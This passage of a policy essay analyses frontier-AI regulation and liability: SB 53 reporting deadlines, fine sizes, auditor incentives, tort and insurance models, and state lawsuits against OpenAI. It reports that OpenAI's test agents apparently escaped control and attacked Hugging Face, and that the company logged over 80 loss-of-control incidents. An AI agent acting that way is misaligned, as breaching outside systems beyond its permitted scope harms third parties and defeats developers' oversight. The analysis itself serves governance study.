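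The deadline also gives companies with worse monitoring longer to report, because the 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. If it never discovers the incident, it doesn't have to report it. The law doesn't define "discover", so Mondaq advises companies to work out a definition for themselves. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for an attack that had begun on 11 July. Had the law applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 4 August, while a company that detected the attack when it began would have had to report by about 26 July.

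In August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This was a notable change for OpenAI, which in 2024 had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that preceded SB 53.

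### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied and that the relevant wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public case under SB 53 appears to have followed.

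California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state's first major action against a frontier developer over safety thus relies mainly on laws much older than the AI industry, although SB 53 could still matter to the case because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law.

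The suit also illustrates how hard it is to investigate a developer. Four months after the attack, the state was still arguing about basic facts. The attorney general says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted documents, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and that he is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

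The European Commission does not appear to have fined any developer of general-purpose models yet. It has had the power to do so for only four months, which is little time to investigate a company and hear its defence.

### Are the fines big enough?

In the hospital example, it takes a fine of $80m to make the filters worth buying if the chance of detection is 25%.

| | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 25% chance of detection |
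|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1m | $250,000 |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3m | $750,000 |
| Needed in the hospital example | $80m | $20m |
| EU AI Act, for a company with a turnover of $40bn | $1.2bn | $300m |

A single fine under SB 53 is far too small to make the filters worthwhile, but the EU's maximum fine is so large that even a one in 60 chance of paying it would be enough.

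Regulators seldom impose the maximum, though. The EU's privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but the largest so far, €1.2bn against Meta in 2023, was about 1% of the company's turnover. If the Commission fined the hospital developer a quarter of the maximum, or $300m, the chance of paying would have to be about one in 15.

The American fines depend heavily on how a court counts violations. SB 53 allows up to $1m "per violation", depending on severity, but does not specify whether a missing safeguard is one violation or a new one each day. If a court counted by the day and imposed the maximum, the fine would reach $80m after 80 days. California courts have sometimes found very large numbers of violations under other laws. In 2020 a judge fined Johnson & Johnson $344m for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting 275,195 violations at $1,250 each. An appeal court later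 reduced the total to $302m.

A manager deciding whether to fit the filters can't know how a court will count. The uncertainty may deter a cautious manager, but one in a hurry can assume that the fine will be $1m.

### Plans that companies write themselves

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named this approach management-based regulation in a 2003 article. The regulator makes companies plan how to control their own risks, instead of telling them what equipment to use or what result to achieve. They argued that this suits industries in which companies differ greatly and the regulator can't easily measure results. Both are true of frontier AI, where developers know far more than the state and nobody can measure the probability of a rare attack.

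A company may write a plan just to satisfy the regulator and carry on as before. Older evidence is moderately encouraging. A 2007 study by the economist Lori Bennear examined American states that required factories to plan how to reduce their toxic pollution, mostly without requiring them to carry out the plans. Factories in those states cut their releases more than factories elsewhere, but the effect was detectable only for the first six years. Planning may have revealed savings that managers had overlooked. Planning would do less for the hospital filters, because the developer already knows about them and doesn't want to pay for them.

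Making the plan binding also gives companies a reason to keep it vague, because a company can be fined under SB 53 for breaking a precise promise but hardly ever for breaking a vague one. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks were already vague just before the law took effect. Legislators could counter this incentive by requiring frameworks to include measurable thresholds, even if each company still chose its own.

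Defenders of the California approach value it mainly for the evidence it produces. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen other contributors, argues that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. It argues that lawmakers could write better rules later if companies first designed their own safeguards and disclosed the evidence behind them, while the government checked their claims. The report concedes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and one now works for the Office of Emergency Services.

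Verification is currently the weakest part. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model. The office, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, would also struggle to compete with AI companies for staff.

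Fixed rules also go out of date quickly. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a reasonable sign of a powerful model in 2025. If developers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computing power, dangerous models will fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. The law's narrow definition of an incident is harder to excuse, because its findings already listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" and "loss of control" among the dangers.

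### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Audits could supply the missing checks if auditors have good reason to be honest. But an auditor that the developer chooses and pays may lose the client over a harsh report. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, half the auditors who exposed frauds lost the client.

The best evidence on this comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues published the results of a two-year experiment there in 2013. Under the normal system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory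 that was over the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

The same changes would be fairly easy to make in AI. A state could collect a fee from each developer and assign its auditor at random, and there is still time to arrange this because SB 315's first audits are more than a year away. But random assignment requires enough competent firms to choose from, and few organisations can currently test the most capable models.

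Tests of AI models are harder to repeat than emissions readings. A second inspector can take a reading from the same chimney, but two good teams may disagree about how much a model helps hackers. Repeat checks would work better on narrower questions, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described and whether the filters were on.

In 2026, California addressed the auditors themselves with two measures, AB 1405 and SB 813. The version of AB 1405 that lawmakers debated in 2025 required AI auditors to enrol with the state and gave the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment lets the state exclude dishonest auditors, but it doesn't change who pays them. An early draft of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give developers equally strong reasons to seek a certificate and to look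 for the most lenient certifier.

### The cost of complying, and federal override

AI companies complain more about having to follow all of these laws than about any one of them. Mondaq lists six other states that are introducing their own AI rules. A company with customers everywhere may need to track several incident definitions, deadlines and types of report, using engineers who could otherwise be working on safety.

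State rules can differ without conflicting. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours satisfies New York's deadline and nearly always California's. Rules conflict when one state forbids what another requires, but so far states have tended to copy each other's frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's.

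The cost argument is stronger for smaller companies. If compliance took $20m a year (an invented figure), that would be 4% of revenue for a company that had just passed SB 53's $500m threshold, but only 0.05% for one with revenue of $40bn. The largest developers can therefore welcome a duty that would hurt a smaller rival. OpenAI's proposal on monitoring fits this pattern, since OpenAI was already paying for such monitoring. But a duty that binds every competitor is also the simplest way out of the two-company race described earlier.

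The industry prefers a single national law that overrides state laws. SB 53 does not apply where Congress has overridden it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the states' laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

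The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported on 1 December 2026 that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Like the whistleblower bill, it will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

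Trahan's version would set a national minimum standard, which would help people in states with no law but leave companies with most of the complications they dislike. A law that also overrode stricter state rules would solve the companies' problem, but protection in every state would then depend on how strict the federal law was. ARI objects to using SB 53 as the national standard because the law's weaknesses would then apply nationwide.

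A narrower bill would impose reporting duties on companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100m or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, report worrying conduct by a model within seven days of judging it material, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Escapes like the one in July would be much more likely to have to be reported under this bill than under SB 53. But a developer could avoid these duties by not selling to the military, and Anthropic, which lost its Pentagon contract, might not be covered.

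## Liability: making the company pay for the harm

Liability, the legal obligation to pay for harm one has caused, applies to developers whether or not they sell to the military. Most of it comes from tort law, which lets people sue whoever injured them. Courts can apply tort law to a new technology without new legislation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability America's "current default governance mechanism" for frontier AI.

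Liability works by raising the borne share, s, which was 0.2 in the hospital example. Using invented figures, s would be 0.2 if investigators traced the attack to the developer's model half the time, victims then won half their cases, and winners recovered 80% of their losses. The developer buys the filters only if s reaches 0.4. If a new law made cases easier to win and victims won 90% of them, s would rise to 0.36, which is still too low. If investigators could also trace 60% of attacks, s would be 0.43 and the filters would be worth buying.

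### One attack, four kinds of claim

Suppose a developer leaves the filters out of its model. A criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital's network, and a patient dies because her doctors can't see her records.

Her family could sue for negligence. A company then pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, as Shavell (2005) explains in the economic survey *Liability for Accidents*. American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. The filters cost $50m and would have prevented $100m of expected harm, so the developer should lose. But the family has to prove this from documents the developer holds, and the developer will blame the criminal. If the hospital sued for its own losses, it would also face the problem that courts often reject negligence claims over purely financial harm.

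Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil, a law professor, gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Courts apply the rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks for others even when done carefully. Weil thinks frontier AI development belongs in this category, but no American court appears to have classified it that way. If one did, the family would only have to prove that the model contributed to the attack.

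Strict liability also affects whether a company releases a model. Suppose the filters cut the probability of an attack from 10% to 5%, which leaves $100m of expected harm. Under negligence, a developer that fitted them owes nothing if an attack still happens, so it would release the model even if it expected to earn only $60m, but it would not if it had to pay for every attack. Shavell describes this as a general weakness of negligence: it makes companies careful but lets them do too much of a dangerous activity.

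In a product liability claim, the family would argue that the model was defective because of its design or a lack of adequate warnings. The patient need not have been a customer. Many courts ask whether a safer design was practical, so the filters would again matter most. The developer could reply that its model is a service rather than a product, or that the model's answers are speech. American courts have only begun to deal with those arguments.

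A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. Governments usually bring these cases, and they can ask a judge to order an end to the danger, so a state could try to have the filters fitted before anyone attacked a hospital. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465m opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had applied nuisance law too broadly.

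### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether companies know more about the risk than the government does, whether they could pay for the harm in full, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does. This favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for harm can choose its own precautions. Liability may also cost less to run, since courts deal only with the cases people bring, while inspectors must check careful companies too. But a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and victims may never learn which model an attacker used. Both problems favour regulation.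 Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities with large hazards to health or the environment.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that it is generally best for governments to use both, because regulators know too little about risks and companies don't always pay for the harm they do.

In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper AI regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers create risks for other people. His case is strong for harms that a company can pay for and that victims can trace to it, such as a faulty agent wiping a business's files. The damage from a biological attack may be more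 than a company can pay for, and victims may be unable to trace it to the company.

Some critics call tort law a "lottery" in which companies pay for harm to sympathetic victims largely regardless of fault. Some randomness doesn't weaken the incentive, since a one in five chance of paying for all the harm deters a company about as much as the certainty of paying for a fifth of it. Randomness is a serious problem if verdicts depend so heavily on sympathy for the victim that a company's precautions don't affect them.

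### A company that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how such companies behave. A developer with $20bn of assets can pay for at most 10% of a $200bn harm, even if it is legally liable for all of it.

Suppose a $50m fix would cut the probability of that harm from 0.5% to 0.4%. The public would gain 0.1% of $200bn, or $200m. Even under strict liability with perfect enforcement, the developer would gain only 0.1% of $20bn, or $20m, so it would not buy the fix.

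Negligence is the weaker rule, but it can work better here. A developer that makes the fix owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. It therefore avoids the whole 0.5% chance of losing $20bn, an expected loss of $100m, by spending $50m. But the developer has to know beforehand what a court will count as sufficient care, and the victims get nothing if the disaster happens despite the fix.

Large developers are richer than this invented one. Anthropic's $131bn in cash and short-term investments last June would have covered about two-thirds of a $200bn harm, but only 1.3% of the damage from a pandemic that cost $10tn. Small companies can be unable to pay for much more ordinary harms. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem among companies that sell AI legal advice, many of which are start-ups with little money. These companies also tend to limit their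 liability by contract, though such a contract would not usually bind someone who hasn't agreed to it, like the hospital patient.

### Charging for near misses

Since nobody could collect full compensation after a catastrophe, Weil wants companies to pay earlier, when something smaller goes wrong. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of a longer article, argues that liability could substantially reduce AI risk but that current law depends too much on proving negligence. His main remedy, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is a new use of punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation and normally reserved for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would base them on the uncompensable harm the company risked causing.

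Suppose the developer with $20bn in the earlier example has a model with a flaw that has a 0.1% chance of causing the $200bn catastrophe. Victims could never collect $180bn of that, so the expected uncollectable harm is $180m. The same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a minor break-in first. If a court charged the developer $1.8bn for the break-in, the expected payment would also be $180m.

Now suppose a fix halves both probabilities. The lower chance of catastrophe is worth $100m to the public. The developer expects to save only $10m under ordinary liability, but the charge for near misses adds another $90m. Its incentive to make the fix then matches the public benefit, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

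The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the jury thought the chance of catastrophe was 1% instead of 0.1%, the bill for the break-in would be $18bn, nearly everything the developer owns. The US Constitution is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. If the break-in did $10m of damage, punitive damages of $1.8bn would be 180 times the compensation.

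Companies might also prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. If a $5m change stopped the minor break-ins but did not change the chance of catastrophe, the developer would save $180m in expected damages and the public would lose the warning those break-ins gave. Weil accepts that this could happen, and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. This limit is sensible, but courts would have to answer another difficult technical question to apply it.

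If a near miss hurts nobody, nobody can sue, so a developer whose model almost escapes from a test would normally pay nothing under this scheme. The problems of measurement and evasion remain even for someone who accepts that AI could be catastrophic and that Weil's proposals are politically possible. Weil says most objections come from people who doubt one of those two points.

### Compulsory insurance

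Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous abilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). The insurer would pay the damages the developer could not, and charge an annual premium for the risk. At a 0.1% annual chance of disaster, cover for the uncollectable $180bn would cost at least $180m a year. An insurer that could verify the fix might halve the premium, saving the developer $90m a year.

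If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has made the fix, it charges the same premium either way. The developer then has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the policy may also protect its own $20bn. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe a company's care and to weaken them when insurers can't. Compulsory insurance can also shut out companies with few assets, which in AI would help the largest developers.

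Insurers may not want to cover catastrophic AI risk anyway. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to a lawsuit against it and four other developers, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. For smaller incidents, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. If insurers didn't consider AI when they priced those policies, developers are getting the cover without any pressure to reduce the risk.

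*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a compromise based on the rules for American nuclear operators. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for certain disasters, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Only the developer would be liable, which would reduce litigation and help to keep premiums down. The cap would be well above what the company could pay by itself. With a cap of $60bn, the developer and its insurers would pay 30% of a $200bn harm instead of 10%, and victims or taxpayers would still bear the other $140bn.

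### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI competed unfairly, partly by misleading people about its safeguards, and created a nuisance by endangering the public with unsafe testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but outsiders can't check that.

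California is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be at most $400,000. It would take at least 16,000 violations by each defendant to reach the $80m fine that would have made the hospital filters worth buying.

The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. That could cost OpenAI far more, but a judge would have to decide how much it had earned from careless testing, even though it sells only the finished model. A court order could matter more than either. For example, a judge could require OpenAI to isolate and monitor its tests, and could punish it for disobeying. SB 53 requires those precautions only if a company writes them into its own framework.

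The Attorney General argues in the complaint that people who use computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Economists make the same point about external harms such as pollution. OpenAI told Associated Press that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. It also objected that the state had singled it out. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents, which gives the objection some force, but a company usually can't excuse the harm it causes by pointing to other companies that do the same.

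Four days earlier, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, under the same unfair competition law. They argue that the companies are developing systems they can't control, and they want court orders rather than damages. Their suit would therefore work more like regulation by a judge than compensation for past harm. The groups face an extra obstacle because, unlike California's attorney general, they must show that they themselves lost money or property to sue under this law.

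### The chatbot cases

Families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots have taken liability claims further than anyone else. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product liability, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

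Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *Raine v. OpenAI* combines claims of strict product liability, negligence and unfair competition. OpenAI denies responsibility, and has argued that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. Other suits have since made the same combination of claims, including *Carrier v. OpenAI*, a wrongful death suit from June 2026. California courts have begun to handle such suits together. Tech Justice Law says that a suit by its client, a recruiter who says ChatGPT made him delusional, joined a coordinated proceeding in February 2026.

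States have followed with their own lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, claiming negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other things. It is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Later that month several states subpoenaed OpenAI over possible harm to users, according to Condon's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). By November at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT's effects on users. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them. No jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of these cases.

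The harm in these suits is easier to trace than it would be for the hospital patient's family, because a saved conversation identifies the company, the user and what the chatbot wrote. Proving that the conversation caused a death is harder. Liability therefore gives companies the strongest incentive in much the same cases as reputation does, those where the victim is a customer.

### The EU's new directive

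The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so developers can't argue that software isn't one, as American developers still can. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The company can't reduce what it owes by showing that a criminal contributed to the harm.

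This would help the patient's family much more than the hospital. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. If injuries to patients made up $500m of the $2bn of damage, the directive could not raise the share the company bears above 0.25, well short of the 0.4 needed for the filters. The hospital would have to claim under national law, which usually requires proving fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

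### What an ignored warning does in court

A company that ignores a warning may have to pay more in damages later. Suppose the tester emails her manager that the model helps users break into hospitals. The email proves that the developer knew of the danger, so the family doesn't have to persuade a jury that it should have known. The email may also justify punitive damages. In 1978 a California jury saw Ford's own crash-test results for the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could burst in a collision, and awarded $125m in punitive damages. The judge cut this to $3.5m.

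Plaintiffs already use warnings in AI cases. Florida alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline and never stopped it. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control. Robbie Miller's email about Uber's test cars would have been powerful evidence if the case had gone to trial.

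The email has a large effect on the developer. In the table, it is assumed to raise the victims' chance of winning from 50% to 90% and to lead courts to double the damages.

| | Nobody wrote the warning down | The email exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Borne share** | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| **What the filters save the developer** | $30m | $82m |
| **What the developer does** | Skips the filters | Buys them for $50m |

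With the email on file, the developer does what the public would want, but it spends $50m instead of facing an expected loss of $30m. That leaves it $20m worse off than if the tester had kept quiet, so it has a financial reason to discourage similar emails.

Some technology companies try to limit what their staff put in writing. In a 2024 antitrust ruling, a federal judge criticised Google for going to great lengths to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had set internal chats to delete after 24 hours by default and had trained employees to be careful about what they wrote. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that, after Frances Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers had advised researchers studying sensitive topics to involve a lawyer or write more vaguely. Meta denied suppressing safety research. Neither example concerns warnings about an AI model, but both companies develop AI models.

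Being candid with officials can hurt a company in the same way. OpenAI told the attorney general's office about the 80 incidents, and the number appeared near the start of the complaint. The next developer to receive a subpoena may define an incident more narrowly.

Strict liability weakens this incentive, because the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger. An email could still lead to punitive damages, but the victims would need it much less to win their case. Under negligence, though, a written record can protect a careful company. If the manager had a second team repeat the test and recorded why that team disagreed with the tester, the developer could show that it took reasonable care even if the tester later proved right. This protection matters because about 70% of the warnings in the earlier example were wrong.

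Lawmakers could also require a developer to keep its test results, the warnings it received and its reasons for each decision. A court could then assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case. The developer would gain nothing by persuading the tester not to put a concern in writing, provided someone could show that she had raised it. Recording every passing worry would be unworkable, so the duty would probably have to start with formal tests and reports.

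Protecting safety reviews is harder to get right. Since 2005, American law has kept certain reports that hospitals prepare for safety organisations out of most lawsuits, so that doctors can discuss mistakes frankly. Courts also generally do not accept a repair made after an accident as proof that the company was negligent. AI developers could get similar protection for reviews carried out in good faith.

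If the law kept the tester's email out of court entirely, though, the share of the harm the developer bears would fall back to 0.2, and it would have no financial reason to act on the email. Protection should therefore cover the reviewers' opinions but leave the test results available to victims. It could also lapse if the company failed to respond within, say, 60 days. Staff could then write freely without adding to the developer's liability, but only if the developer dealt with what they wrote.
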